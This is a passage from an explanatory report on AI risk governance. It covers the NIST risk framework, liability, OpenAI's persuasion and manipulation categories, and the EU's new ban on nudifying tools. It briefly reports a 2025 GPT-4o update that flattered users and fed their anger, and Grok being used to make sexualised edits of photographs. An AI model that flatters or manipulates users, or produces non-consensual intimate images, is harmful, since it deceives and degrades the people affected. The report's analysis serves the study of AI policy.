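| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably not liable, as the member was a user and not a third party | Probably not liable, for the same reason | Not liable as a developer |
| US negligence law | Must take reasonable care | Must take reasonable care | Must take reasonable care |

The EU Act imposes duties on all three firms, but none of the duties in its row would have prevented the injury. Systemic risk concerns large-scale harm, and the member already knew that the coach was a chatbot. The fine-tuning firm also does not have the duties of a model provider, because its training used far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

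Ordinary negligence law is more useful to the injured member because it requires reasonable care from companies of any size. The fine-tuning firm is the most likely defendant, since it chose the training conversations and sold the product as a diet coach. The gym might be liable if it ignored complaints, while the laboratory could argue that it had no control over the changes. But the member would have to prove that someone's carelessness caused the injury, and a 12-person firm may be unable to pay.

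Europe's new product liability directive makes it easier for victims to claim compensation. It counts software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove carelessness. A firm that substantially modifies a product and then sells it can be liable as its manufacturer.

The result under the AI Act would change if the same small firm had trained the model to score loan applicants. Annex III lists credit scoring, so from December 2027 the firm would have all the duties of a provider of a high-risk system, and the lender would have the duties of a deployer.

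### Small firms and modified models

Company-based rules deliberately leave out the fine-tuning firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to spare startups compliance costs and concentrate scarce regulatory expertise on the developers with the most dangerous systems. Safeguards at a large laboratory can also protect people who use products built on its models, but that protection is weaker for open-weight models because a firm that fine-tunes one can remove its safeguards, sometimes by accident.

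A large company might also try to escape the rules by splitting its research budget among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking and labour law, and SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue together. With so few companies at the frontier, an attempt would be easy to spot. None of this helps with a firm that really is small.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, but they argue that the leading developers would still need special rules because the newest systems would pose risks of their own. On regulating everyone else, they write that "we do not have any very good answer". They favour making critical infrastructure harder to attack, because restricting who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without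 international cooperation.

### Harm from ordinary conduct

Some harms come from many parties who each behave normally. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, employers use a free tool to predict whether job applicants will be arrested within a year. People who resemble past offenders struggle to find work, and some steal to get by. Police use the same tool to choose whom to investigate, and the resulting arrests make its predictions look accurate. Each employer is only trying to avoid a risky hire, and no single employer causes the cycle. The decision tree classifies this as diffusion of responsibility, but that label does not give anyone a duty to stop it.

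Lawmakers can create a duty even where nobody is clearly at fault. Critch and Russell compare such cases to lead in food, where the amount in one meal may be imperceptible but years of meals can damage people's minds. Food regulation makes producers responsible for what they sell, which works because inspectors can measure the lead in each product.

The arrest tool is easier to regulate by use. The EU already bans systems that predict crimes by particular people solely from their profile or personality. That ban would probably cover these employers, and no one would need to work out how much each one contributed. The fall in illustrators' pay is harder to regulate this way. A publisher that cuts its costs by switching to generated images does nothing unlawful, and it isn't obvious what limit to set on each publisher's share of the loss.

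## The case for a process without a fixed list, as in NIST's framework

The other schemes require someone to decide in advance which uses, capabilities, harms or companies matter. The alternative is to have each organisation follow a set procedure, without a fixed list, to look for risks in its own systems. People who work with a system every day can notice problems that legislators would not think to list.

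A clinic might use software to predict which patients will miss their appointments and book a second patient into those slots. Patients who have missed appointments before, perhaps because they rely on an unreliable bus, would then regularly share a slot and wait longer than everyone else. The receptionists could notice this within weeks, but a list of dangerous uses would probably omit appointment scheduling. The Colorado General Assembly's new law on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), expressly excludes routine scheduling that does not materially influence access to a service.

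Risks also change after a system goes into use. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) warns that the data behind a system can shift unexpectedly and that laboratory tests may not match results in practice. Developers often do not know how customers will use a system, and customers may not realise that their use creates risks the developer never considered. The clinic can check its waiting times every month, but a statutory list changes only when someone with legal power amends it. A process can also cover the many systems in the EU's low-risk tier.

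### How the framework works

In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to write the framework. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST wrote it for organisations of any size in any sector.

NIST defines risk much as Guide 51 does, and groups possible harms into those affecting people, organisations and ecosystems. The clinic's software could harm patients through long waits, the clinic through a lawsuit, and the environment through the electricity it uses. NIST gives examples of harms but does not require anyone to check for any particular harm.

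It does describe seven traits of a trustworthy system:

- valid and reliable: it does its intended job consistently
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and recovers from failures
- accountable and transparent: people can find out about the system and its results
- explainable and interpretable: people can understand how it works and what its output means
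- privacy-enhanced: it protects personal information and people's control over it
- fair, with harmful bias managed

These traits can conflict. The clinic might predict absences more accurately if it used patients' home addresses, but that would reduce their privacy. NIST notes that analysis can identify such a trade-off, but how to resolve it depends on the values at stake.

The procedure has four functions, which NIST divides into 72 desired outcomes.

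| Function | What the organisation does | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and trains staff | Makes one manager answerable for the scheduling software |
| Map | Describes the system's purpose, setting and possible effects | Records that some patients depend on unreliable buses |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | Compares waiting times between groups of patients |
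| Manage | Ranks the risks, responds to them and plans for failures | Limits double-booking and sends reminders instead |

Govern runs through the other three functions, Map, Measure and Manage. Most organisations would start with Govern and go on to Map, which should give them enough information to decide whether to build or use the system. But NIST says the outcomes are not a checklist, and an organisation may select only some of them. NIST is taking a similar approach to testing. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method that helps organisations design their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

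The framework also leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, which is how much risk it is ready to bear to achieve its goals. NIST tells organisations to follow any limit already set by a law or an industry rule, and otherwise to define a reasonable one themselves. One limit for everyone would be hard to write, since an error rate that is harmless in film recommendations could be deadly in surgery.

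NIST does say that if severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating high-risk AI, acknowledges this passage but points out that companies are free to ignore the framework's recommendations. Even a company that accepts the passage has to judge for itself when a risk is catastrophic.

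### The list in the generative AI profile

Without a list, thousands of organisations have to work out the same risks separately. In July 2024 NIST published a profile for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1. A profile applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) reports that this one identifies twelve risk areas and suggests more than 200 actions, each linked to one of the four functions. The twelve areas are:

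- CBRN information or capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation: false content that a system presents confidently
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenization: unfair results for some groups, or output that becomes too uniform
- human-AI configuration: people trusting a system too much or becoming emotionally attached to it
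- information integrity: for example, disinformation campaigns
- information security: including easier cyberattacks and attacks on AI systems themselves
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content: including synthetic sexual images of children
- value chain and component integration: problems that come from other suppliers' data, software or models

Like MIT's repository, the profile mixes harms, such as abusive content, with sources of harm, such as a supplier's faulty data. It also has no thresholds and only suggests actions, whereas OpenAI's High threshold for biology can hold back a release.

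The list is still useful as a reminder. An employer using a generative system to screen CVs would at least see "harmful bias" listed and have a reason to test for it. But the employer in the earlier example, who compared only men and women, could tick off that entry without checking for age bias.

Other researchers have added thresholds. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) expands the part of Map where an organisation sets its risk tolerance, with guidance on which catastrophic risks a developer should treat as unacceptable. Both a list of risks and a set of thresholds are therefore available for the most general models, but neither is compulsory. NIST is now revising the main framework, partly because the White House told it, in a July 2025 plan, to remove references to certain subjects, according to a notice on NIST's *Executive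 Summary* (2023).

### How a harm to outsiders drops out

A better prompt might have prevented the oversight of the employer who never checked age. A harm can also disappear from the process after the organisation has noticed it.

Imagine a parcel company whose route-planning software sends 200 vans a day down a narrow residential street to avoid a busy main road. The detour saves $300,000 a year in drivers' time. Residents sleep badly and no longer let their children cross the road alone, losses they would value at $500,000 a year. The detour's only cost to the company is $10,000 a year for answering complaints. The table applies five of the outcomes in the NIST framework's Map function to this case.

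| Outcome in Map | What the company records | The residents' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes and possible impacts (1.1) | Faster deliveries, more traffic on residential streets | Appears in the record |
| Business value (1.4) | $300,000 saved each year | Does not appear |
| Risk tolerance (1.5) | No traffic offences, and at most 2% of parcels late | No limit applies to it |
| Costs, in relation to risk tolerance (3.2) | $10,000 a year for complaints | Appears only as complaints |
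| Likelihood and size of each impact (5.1) | Certain but minor | Ranks near the bottom |

A conscientious team could do better, because NIST includes non-monetary costs in outcome 3.2 and outside feedback in outcome 5.1. But the company would still judge those costs against its own risk tolerance. Keeping the vans on the main road would cost the company $300,000 and save it only $10,000, although residents would gain far more than the company would lose.

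In the Manage function, the company ranks its risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, and it may accept a risk. It should then document the remaining risk for the system's buyers and end users. The residents are neither, so this outcome gives the company no reason to tell them anything.

NIST notes that the communities a system harms, like these residents, may not be its direct users, and its Measure outcomes include a way for them to report problems. But it recommends consulting them on assessments only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company that has already decided the harm is tolerable has little reason to ask them.

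Ordinary business practice adds to the problem. In October 2026, NIST announced a draft that would have organisations describe technology risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms" (*Revision Now Available for Public Comment*, 2026). This helps executives compare the risks and divide a budget between them. But a resident's lost sleep does not fit any of the three unless it costs the company money or damages its reputation.

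NIST acknowledges that using the framework alone will not provide the right incentives. If the city closed the street to vans, the company would have to include that limit in its risk tolerance, and the same process would protect the residents. The process therefore protects outsiders best when someone other than the company has already decided which harms they should not have to bear.

### How a voluntary process gains legal force

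A contract can make the voluntary framework binding on a company. A hospital, for example, could require a software supplier to follow it and end the contract if the supplier did not. Compliance is difficult to check because suppliers can choose which of the framework's outcomes to pursue.

The check is easier with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, because an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes it from ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidelines on managing AI risk. A certificate shows that the supplier has procedures for managing AI, but not that a particular product is harmless. A contract usually protects only the parties to it, so if a shop required the parcel company to hold a certificate, the residents could not normally sue over a breach.

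Courts and regulators can also use voluntary guidance to judge whether a company was careful enough. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators and plaintiffs. A company could still ignore the profile, but after a breach it might have to explain why.

In banking, government examiners can question the process a bank uses to sort its AI risks. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, and its components include risk classification, testing, human controls and internal audit.

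Under Colorado's 2024 AI Act, companies that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 could use that to support an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant avoid liability by proving certain facts. The act would also have required risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked the act's enforcement before its start date of 30 June 2026, while a legal challenge continued. On 14 May, the governor signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaces the act.

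The new law does not mention NIST or ISO and has no defence for companies that use their frameworks. It also drops the risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. Instead, companies must tell people when automated technology will materially influence a decision about matters such as a job, a home or a loan. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the technology's role within 30 days. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, where commercially reasonable.

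If the older job applicant from the first example applied in Colorado after the law takes effect, they would therefore learn that software had helped to reject them. The new law does not require the employer to compare rejection rates by age, though a serious risk-management programme might have included that comparison. The applicant can still sue under existing discrimination law, and Colorado's legislation divides fault between the employer and the software's developer.

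Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and companies normally have 60 days to correct a violation first. The legislature set aside $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming it would take less than half of one full-time employee's time. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

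Draft rules from October keep that date. The attorney general has said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, says this promise is not binding and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties.

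Similar defences may survive elsewhere. AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* (2026), an online guide written before Colorado's repeal, also lists Texas among the states whose safe harbours refer to the framework. Such a defence gives companies a reason to do the work, but it rewards them for following the procedure, whatever the result. The parcel company's records would look complete even though its vans were still using the street.

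### Whether the framework reduces harm

No published study appears to have tested whether organisations that use the NIST framework cause less harm than similar ones that do not. In 2023 NIST left evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to future work. It encouraged users to check whether the framework had improved their ability to manage risks, for example through better policies, processes and measurements. An organisation could improve all of these without reducing the number of people it harms.

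Researchers have studied how organisations adopt the framework. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024) turned it into a maturity model, a scale for judging how thoroughly an organisation manages its AI risks, and warned that investors and consumers may struggle to judge this using the framework itself. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) examines the difficulty of adoption from the perspectives of people in different roles.

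These problems also make it hard to measure the framework's effect on harm. Two companies can both say they use the framework when one pursues all 72 outcomes and the other only ten. Companies that volunteer are probably already more careful, so a lower rate of harm among them would not prove that the framework caused it. *Affirmative safety* credits NIST with the more modest achievement of creating a common language for discussing AI risk, and argues that the framework should not replace binding rules.

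A narrower test would be feasible. NIST mentions hiring as a possible subject for a profile. Researchers could recruit employers willing to use a hiring profile, randomly choose which ones start first, and compare the two groups' rejection rates by age before the rest begin.

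## Does the scheme decide what is governed, or record a decision already made?

Every scheme described so far leaves some harms out. The gaps may come from how a scheme sorts risks, in which case a different way of sorting would have covered those harms. Or the people who wrote the scheme may have already decided which harms to deal with and picked categories to match, in which case a new way of sorting would leave the same gaps.

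### Categories as causes and as results

The sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argued in *Sorting Things Out* (1999) that categories have effects of their own. They studied the international classification of diseases, the racial classification of people in apartheid South Africa, and a list of nursing tasks compiled by researchers in Iowa. Hospital records had mostly left out what nurses do. Once a task had a name and a code, a hospital could count it and budget for it, and managers could also use the codes to monitor nurses. People soon stop noticing a classification built into an organisation's forms and databases, but it still affects what they count.

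Something similar can happen in an AI company. If cybersecurity is a category in its safety policy, someone has to design tests for it, run them before each release and report the results. Nobody has to do this for a harm without a category, even if many employees worry about it.

The law professor Margot Kaminski made a related argument about the idea of risk itself in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). Lawmakers who treat AI's harms as risks tend to assume that the technology will go ahead and ask how its makers can limit the damage. This approach works best for harms that are measurable across a population, and it usually gives an injured person no claim of their own. The older job applicant, for instance, needs discrimination law to get compensation.

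In *The Government of Risk* (2001), Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin investigated why Britain regulated some dangers strictly and others hardly at all. They compared nine sets of rules, on subjects such as dangerous dogs, radon gas and pesticide residues, and tested three explanations: that governments step in where markets and courts cannot cope, that they follow public opinion, and that organised interests get the rules they want. None explained all nine cases, but under each explanation, the categories in a law result from pressures that existed before anyone drafted it.

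The law on dangerous dogs shows how a scheme can both record a decision already made and decide what is governed. After heavy press coverage of attacks, Parliament banned pit bull terriers and three other types of dog in 1991. Public alarm led to this choice of category. The police could then seize a placid dog because it looked like a pit bull, so the category affected enforcement in ways that had little to do with the original attacks.

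The order of events can help separate the two accounts. Hood and colleagues divided any system of risk control into setting standards, gathering information and changing behaviour, which in AI governance correspond roughly to the published text, testing and enforcement. If the categories determine what gets attention, the text should change first and testing or enforcement should follow. If existing priorities determine the categories, staff, money or public attention should move first, and the text may change later or never.

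The three cases below are a biased sample because each involves a list that somebody changed or tried to change. People usually rewrite a list when someone powerful is paying attention to it, so these cases will make politics look more important than it usually is. The less visible influence of lists that Bowker and Star described happens mostly in the years when nobody changes them.

### OpenAI and persuasion

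OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. Persuasion meant convincing people to change their beliefs or to act on them. A model rated High could persuade about as well as someone who shifts opinion across a whole country, and one rated Critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Under the framework, OpenAI would not release a model that still rated High after safeguards.

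OpenAI rated GPT-4o, a 2024 model, Medium for persuasion and Low for everything else. For its next major model, o1, it compared the model's arguments with human ones from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The model's arguments were more persuasive than roughly 80 to 90% of the human ones, and OpenAI rated o1 Medium too. By then OpenAI had published ratings for the persuasion category, but the category had never blocked a release.

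In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Tracked Categories, saying that the risks of persuasion did not fit the five criteria. It referred to its definition of severe harm, which suggests that persuasion failed on severity, but it did not go through the criteria one by one. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its support for C2PA, a standards group for labelling where images and videos come from, and for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

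OpenAI introduced the five criteria and removed persuasion in the same document, so outsiders cannot tell whether the criteria ruled persuasion out or whether OpenAI wrote them knowing that they would. In a footnote, OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published two months earlier, as a partial source for the criteria. That framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A test that Meta had used to justify a short list helped OpenAI shorten its own. This gives some support to the idea that categories spread and have effects, although nobody obliged OpenAI to borrow the test.

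In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which lists the risk again under a different name. The table compares the two texts.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Persuasion | Harmful manipulation |
| Place in the scheme | Outside it | One of four systemic risks |
| Examples | Manipulating political views, campaigning, lobbying, influence operations | Influence operations, election interference, other coordinated campaigns |
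| Thresholds | None | None, though the other three risks have three tiers each |
| Assessment before release | None required, but OpenAI continues to study models' persuasive and relational abilities | Approach at an early stage, with no estimate yet of severity or probability |
| Main safeguards | Rules on use, and investigations of misuse | Safeguards around the model, such as monitoring after release |
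| Reason for the document | OpenAI's own policy on severe harm | Legal requirements in the EU and California |

The two documents classify manipulation in opposite ways, but in both OpenAI relies mainly on watching how people use its models. OpenAI explains the missing tiers for manipulation by calling its approach exploratory. This cannot be the whole explanation, because it also calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory and published those anyway. The gap matters because OpenAI decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable by reviewing the tiers for each category, and manipulation has none.

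OpenAI argues that a persuasive message does little damage until someone sends it to millions of people, so tests on the model alone would miss most of the danger. This is a fair point about influence operations, but it applies less well to a chatbot that manipulates the person it is talking to. OpenAI's own tests in 2024 also showed that it could measure at least part of a model's ability to persuade, although it is unclear how well scores on Reddit arguments predict the risk of election interference.

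The return of manipulation in 2026 is the clearest evidence in this case that one list can change another. OpenAI left its Preparedness Framework unchanged and wrote a second document with a different list. The EU's Code of Practice, unlike California's law, covers manipulation, so in the same month OpenAI included or omitted the risk depending on whose categories it was using. The practical effect is much less clear. A regulator can now ask OpenAI how it assesses manipulation, and under the AI Act's original timetable the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026, but no fine or order about manipulation appears to have followed.

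When OpenAI removed persuasion from its Tracked Categories in 2025, persuasion no longer had a threshold that could stop a release. OpenAI also no longer had to report on it, because the company promises to publish test results only for those categories. OpenAI may have continued testing internally, but outsiders lost the rating that let them follow the results.

A problem that has no test can reach users even when testers notice signs of it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage their doubts and anger, and it withdrew the update within days. It later admitted that it had no specific release test for this behaviour. Some expert testers had felt something was wrong, but the available measurements looked good and OpenAI went ahead. Bowker and Star would have expected the measurements to outweigh the testers' concerns. Dropping persuasion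 did not cause the mistake, though, since a test of written arguments would probably not have detected flattery. OpenAI then promised to add a test for flattery, but did not put it on any list of severe risks.

The 2025 decision has other possible explanations. The 2024 American elections, which had made persuasion a pressing subject, were over. Less charitably, OpenAI may have worried that later models would reach the High level and be impossible to release without new safeguards, though it had not reported any result close to that level. Industry-wide pressures alone cannot explain the decision, because Google DeepMind faced the same ones and added a threshold for manipulation five months later.

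### NIST and three unwanted subjects

In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The administration presented this as a way to protect free speech. It also wanted the AI that the government buys to reflect truth and not "social engineering agendas".

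More than sixteen months later, NIST appears not to have published the revision. In March 2026, its slides for outside advisers listed a revised framework under "Looking Ahead" (NIST, 2026). In June, NIST still offered version 1.0 for download and described it as under revision. In August, the online text of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) carried a similar notice and still had the old wording, including its references to inequitable outcomes and to the planet.

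A literal edit might remove fairly little. One outcome in the Govern function calls for prioritising workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risks, and it would presumably be deleted. But fairness, with harmful bias managed, is one of NIST's seven traits of a trustworthy system, and an employer can test a CV ranker for age bias without using any of the unwanted terms. The framework also calls for assessing a system's environmental impact, which is broader than climate change. Misinformation appears mainly in the separate profile for generative AI, which the instruction may not cover.

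NIST's work changed well before its framework did. In February 2025, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* reported that the administration's mass dismissals of recently hired staff would hit the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST so new that most of its staff were on probation. In March, the institute issued a new agreement for its outside research partners. B&T's *Trump wants America first AI in a bid to remove AI safety*, citing Wired, reports that the agreement dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members. Earlier agreements had encouraged researchers to find and fix bias by gender, race, age or wealth, including the kind that hurt the older job applicant. The White House told NIST to edit its framework four months after the new agreement.

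The government later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the March 2026 slides, it tests models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, measures how easily attackers can hijack AI agents, and evaluates Chinese models, including for whether they repeat Communist Party narratives. Priorities changed first, then staffing and testing, but the framework's text, including its list, has not yet changed. This is close to what Hood and colleagues would predict when a government changes hands.

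The Action Plan is also a list, however, and it may have steered NIST in turn. The plan names NIST in more than 25 actions, and the slides match almost every project to one of them. NIST has also delivered work on some of these actions. Its November notice, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), announces a report on handling AI incidents that NIST wrote in response to the plan. But a label on a slide is weak evidence that the plan caused a project, because the slides also file under one of the plan's actions a blog post on the hijacking of AI agents that NIST published in January 2025, six months before the plan existed.

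Misinformation, one of the unwanted subjects, has also survived inside NIST for a different purpose. In May 2026, NIST renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations that help with its research, the NIST AI Consortium, and turned it towards measurement, innovation and adoption. One of its six task groups, whose name still begins with "Bias Effects", will work with the US intelligence agencies' research arm on problems that include misinformation, so that analysts can rely on language models. Public money therefore still funds work on misinformation where it threatens intelligence work, while the framework that ordinary companies use is due to lose its references to the subject.

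There is less evidence about companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter's guide *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) warned that companies relying on the framework might have to add to it to stay protected against the risks it would no longer cover. In May 2026, ten months after the instruction, OpenAI still named the NIST framework among the standards that informed its approach. Because the framework is voluntary, companies can keep using the 2023 version whatever NIST publishes next. Nobody appears to have surveyed whether companies have stopped checking for bias or misinformation.

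It would be hard to isolate the framework's effect even with a survey, because on the same day the White House ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standard of neutrality. The law firm Fenwick's *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan* quotes the rule that developers must not intentionally encode "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless a user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A developer that changed its models after July 2025 might have done so to win a government contract, not because of NIST's wording.

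American party politics is not the full explanation either. Britain's Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or the spread of disinformation. The British and American governments agreed on little else about social policy, but both wanted to be seen as friendly to AI companies, and both were worried about security.

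NIST can change its wording quickly when the change takes little work. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged. Within five weeks, NIST was describing its May workshop on AI incidents as one on "SI incident management". A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on "SI systems". The new words describe the same technology, and nothing suggests that anyone tests or secures it differently because of them.

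### The EU and nudifying apps

A nudifying tool turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic image of them naked. The AI Act of 2024 did not ban such tools. It required the images they produce to be labelled, but a label does not stop a fake nude picture of a schoolgirl from humiliating her.

Other laws already covered much of the harm. Data-protection rules restrict what a company can do with someone's photograph, and in October 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company behind Clothoff, a nudifying app, to stop processing Italian users' data. EU law on child sexual abuse covered realistic images. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states, by June 2027, to make it a crime to share manipulated intimate images without consent. These rules mainly apply to people who make or share a picture and platforms that spread it, and no EU rule banned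 companies outright from selling nudifying tools.

The lawmakers who wrote the 2024 Act could easily have known about tools that make fake nude pictures. One such app, DeepNude, made headlines in 2019. In September 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo circulated fake nude pictures of more than twenty girls from local schools. A Spanish court later sentenced fifteen minors to probation for it. The Act already had a list of banned practices, so lawmakers could have added these tools without changing its structure, but they did not.

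| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act without a ban on nudifying tools |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, also without a ban |
| Around New Year 2026 | Users get Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to undress people in photographs |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and Council agree on an Omnibus that includes the ban |
| 16 and 29 June 2026 | Parliament and then the Council approve the text |
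| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban starts to apply |

The Grok scandal is the obvious reason for the change. Users had publicly posted sexualised edits of photographs of women, and in some cases children, on X, one of the world's largest social networks. Several governments protested, and the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) dates the political agreement to 7 May, about four months after the scandal. The sequence fits the view that public opinion determines the categories, though it does not prove that the ban would have failed without the scandal.

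Practice also changed before the legal text did. X restricted Grok's image editing in January 2026, under pressure from bad publicity and from regulators using older laws. The EU institutions had not yet agreed on the new ban, so it had no legal force.

The ban does add something. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It applies to systems designed for these purposes and to some others, which could include a general image editor whose maker should have foreseen the result. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes that the ban applies to selling such a system, putting it into service and using it. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) calls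 the ban on intimate images conditional but points out that it carries the Act's highest penalties, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The main change is that a company selling an app that makes fake nudes now has a duty of its own. The Act does not treat a person using AI for private purposes as a deployer, so a boy who uses such an app on a classmate's picture will still answer mainly to criminal law. The seller's duty is too new for any authority to have fined anyone for breaching it, and it will be hard to enforce against sellers who hide their identity or operate from outside Europe.

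Timing may explain the speed of the change as much as outrage does. The Omnibus was already before Parliament and the Council, and it had to become law before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk duties it postponed would otherwise have begun. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) describes its publication on 24 July as coming "at the very last minute". Lawmakers who wanted a ban could add it to this bill, whereas a separate ban would have needed a new proposal from the Commission and probably a longer negotiation.

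Sorting by use also helped. Article 5 is a list of forbidden practices that already had penalties and national authorities behind it, so lawmakers could add nudifying tools to it in two paragraphs. A scheme built on capability thresholds would have had much more trouble. A rule for the most capable models would miss most nudifying apps, because a small model trained at little cost can edit photographs realistically, and regulating that ability itself would catch thousands of harmless programs. The harm lies in the tool's purpose and the lack of consent, and a list of uses can describe both.

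But lawmakers did not always use a suitable list when they had one, since the same Omnibus left biased permit and licence tools off Annex III. There had been no scandal about permits, and a person whose application a biased tool marks down may never find out, whereas the women whose pictures Grok altered could see the results.

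## Which harms existing rules and policies leave out

Lawmakers knew about biased permit tools when they left them off Annex III. To find omissions nobody has pointed out, researchers compare many laws and policies with a list of harms and note which harms few documents mention. Several such studies have appeared since October 2025. They use different lists, documents and scoring methods, so a gap that appears in all of them is unlikely to result from one team's choices.

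### A thousand documents and a language model

The largest study, by MIT researchers and CSET, uses MIT's 24 subdomains as its list of harms and takes its documents from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, regulations and standards. The team used a language model to classify the documents because doing it by hand would take a very long time. According to CSET, the researchers first tested five models on six documents and compared the results with the judgments of six human reviewers. They chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which classified more than 950 documents for the pilot in October 2025.

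The test covered only six documents, or 144 judgments about risk across 24 subdomains, and six texts cannot represent every kind of document in the archive. In April 2026 the MIT AI Risk Repository published an update covering more than 1,000 documents. According to a summary of its report, the team replaced the five-point scale with three more reliable grades (no coverage, minimal coverage and good coverage) and rewrote the instructions to make the model less overconfident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* presents the results as indicative because a systematic validation study is still under way.

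| | Pilot, October 2025 | Update, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most covered | Governance failure; security weaknesses in AI systems; lack of transparency | The same three, plus loss of privacy and lack of capability or robustness |
| Least covered | AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks; devaluation of human effort | The same three, plus concentration of power and environmental harm |

The result for "governance failure", the harm that follows when laws and oversight fail to keep up with AI, is unusable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* explains that the model does not understand this subdomain well enough. The model tended to count a document as covering it whenever the text used a broad term such as "risk management", which is common in AI governance documents.

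The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain* page warns of a general tendency to count a risk as covered when a text merely contains governance language. This error inflates the high scores and makes the low ones more believable. If a generous reader finds few documents about the devaluation of human effort, a stricter reader would probably find even fewer.

A bigger limitation is the sample. Most of the documents are English-language proposals from the US government, mainly at federal level, so the map gives little information about Europe or China. The sample also affects which sectors appear to get attention. The pilot found most coverage of public administration, scientific research and national security, and least of accommodation and food services, arts and entertainment, and property. A legislature that writes many rules for its own agencies will produce this pattern. Still, illustrators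 who lose income to generated images work in one of the least covered sectors, and their loss of income is among the least covered harms.

### Twenty-one instruments and 29 risks

Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, took a smaller and more international sample. It has 21 laws, voluntary frameworks, company policies and joint declarations, chosen for their prominence, geographic spread and relevance to the most advanced AI. Franklin scored each against 29 risk subcategories in eight groups, on this scale:

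- 0: the document does not mention the risk.
- 1: it mentions the risk, for example in a preamble, but contains no working provisions.
- 2: it has specific requirements, guidelines or recommended practices.
- 3: it backs specific provisions with audits, penalties, licensing or oversight bodies.

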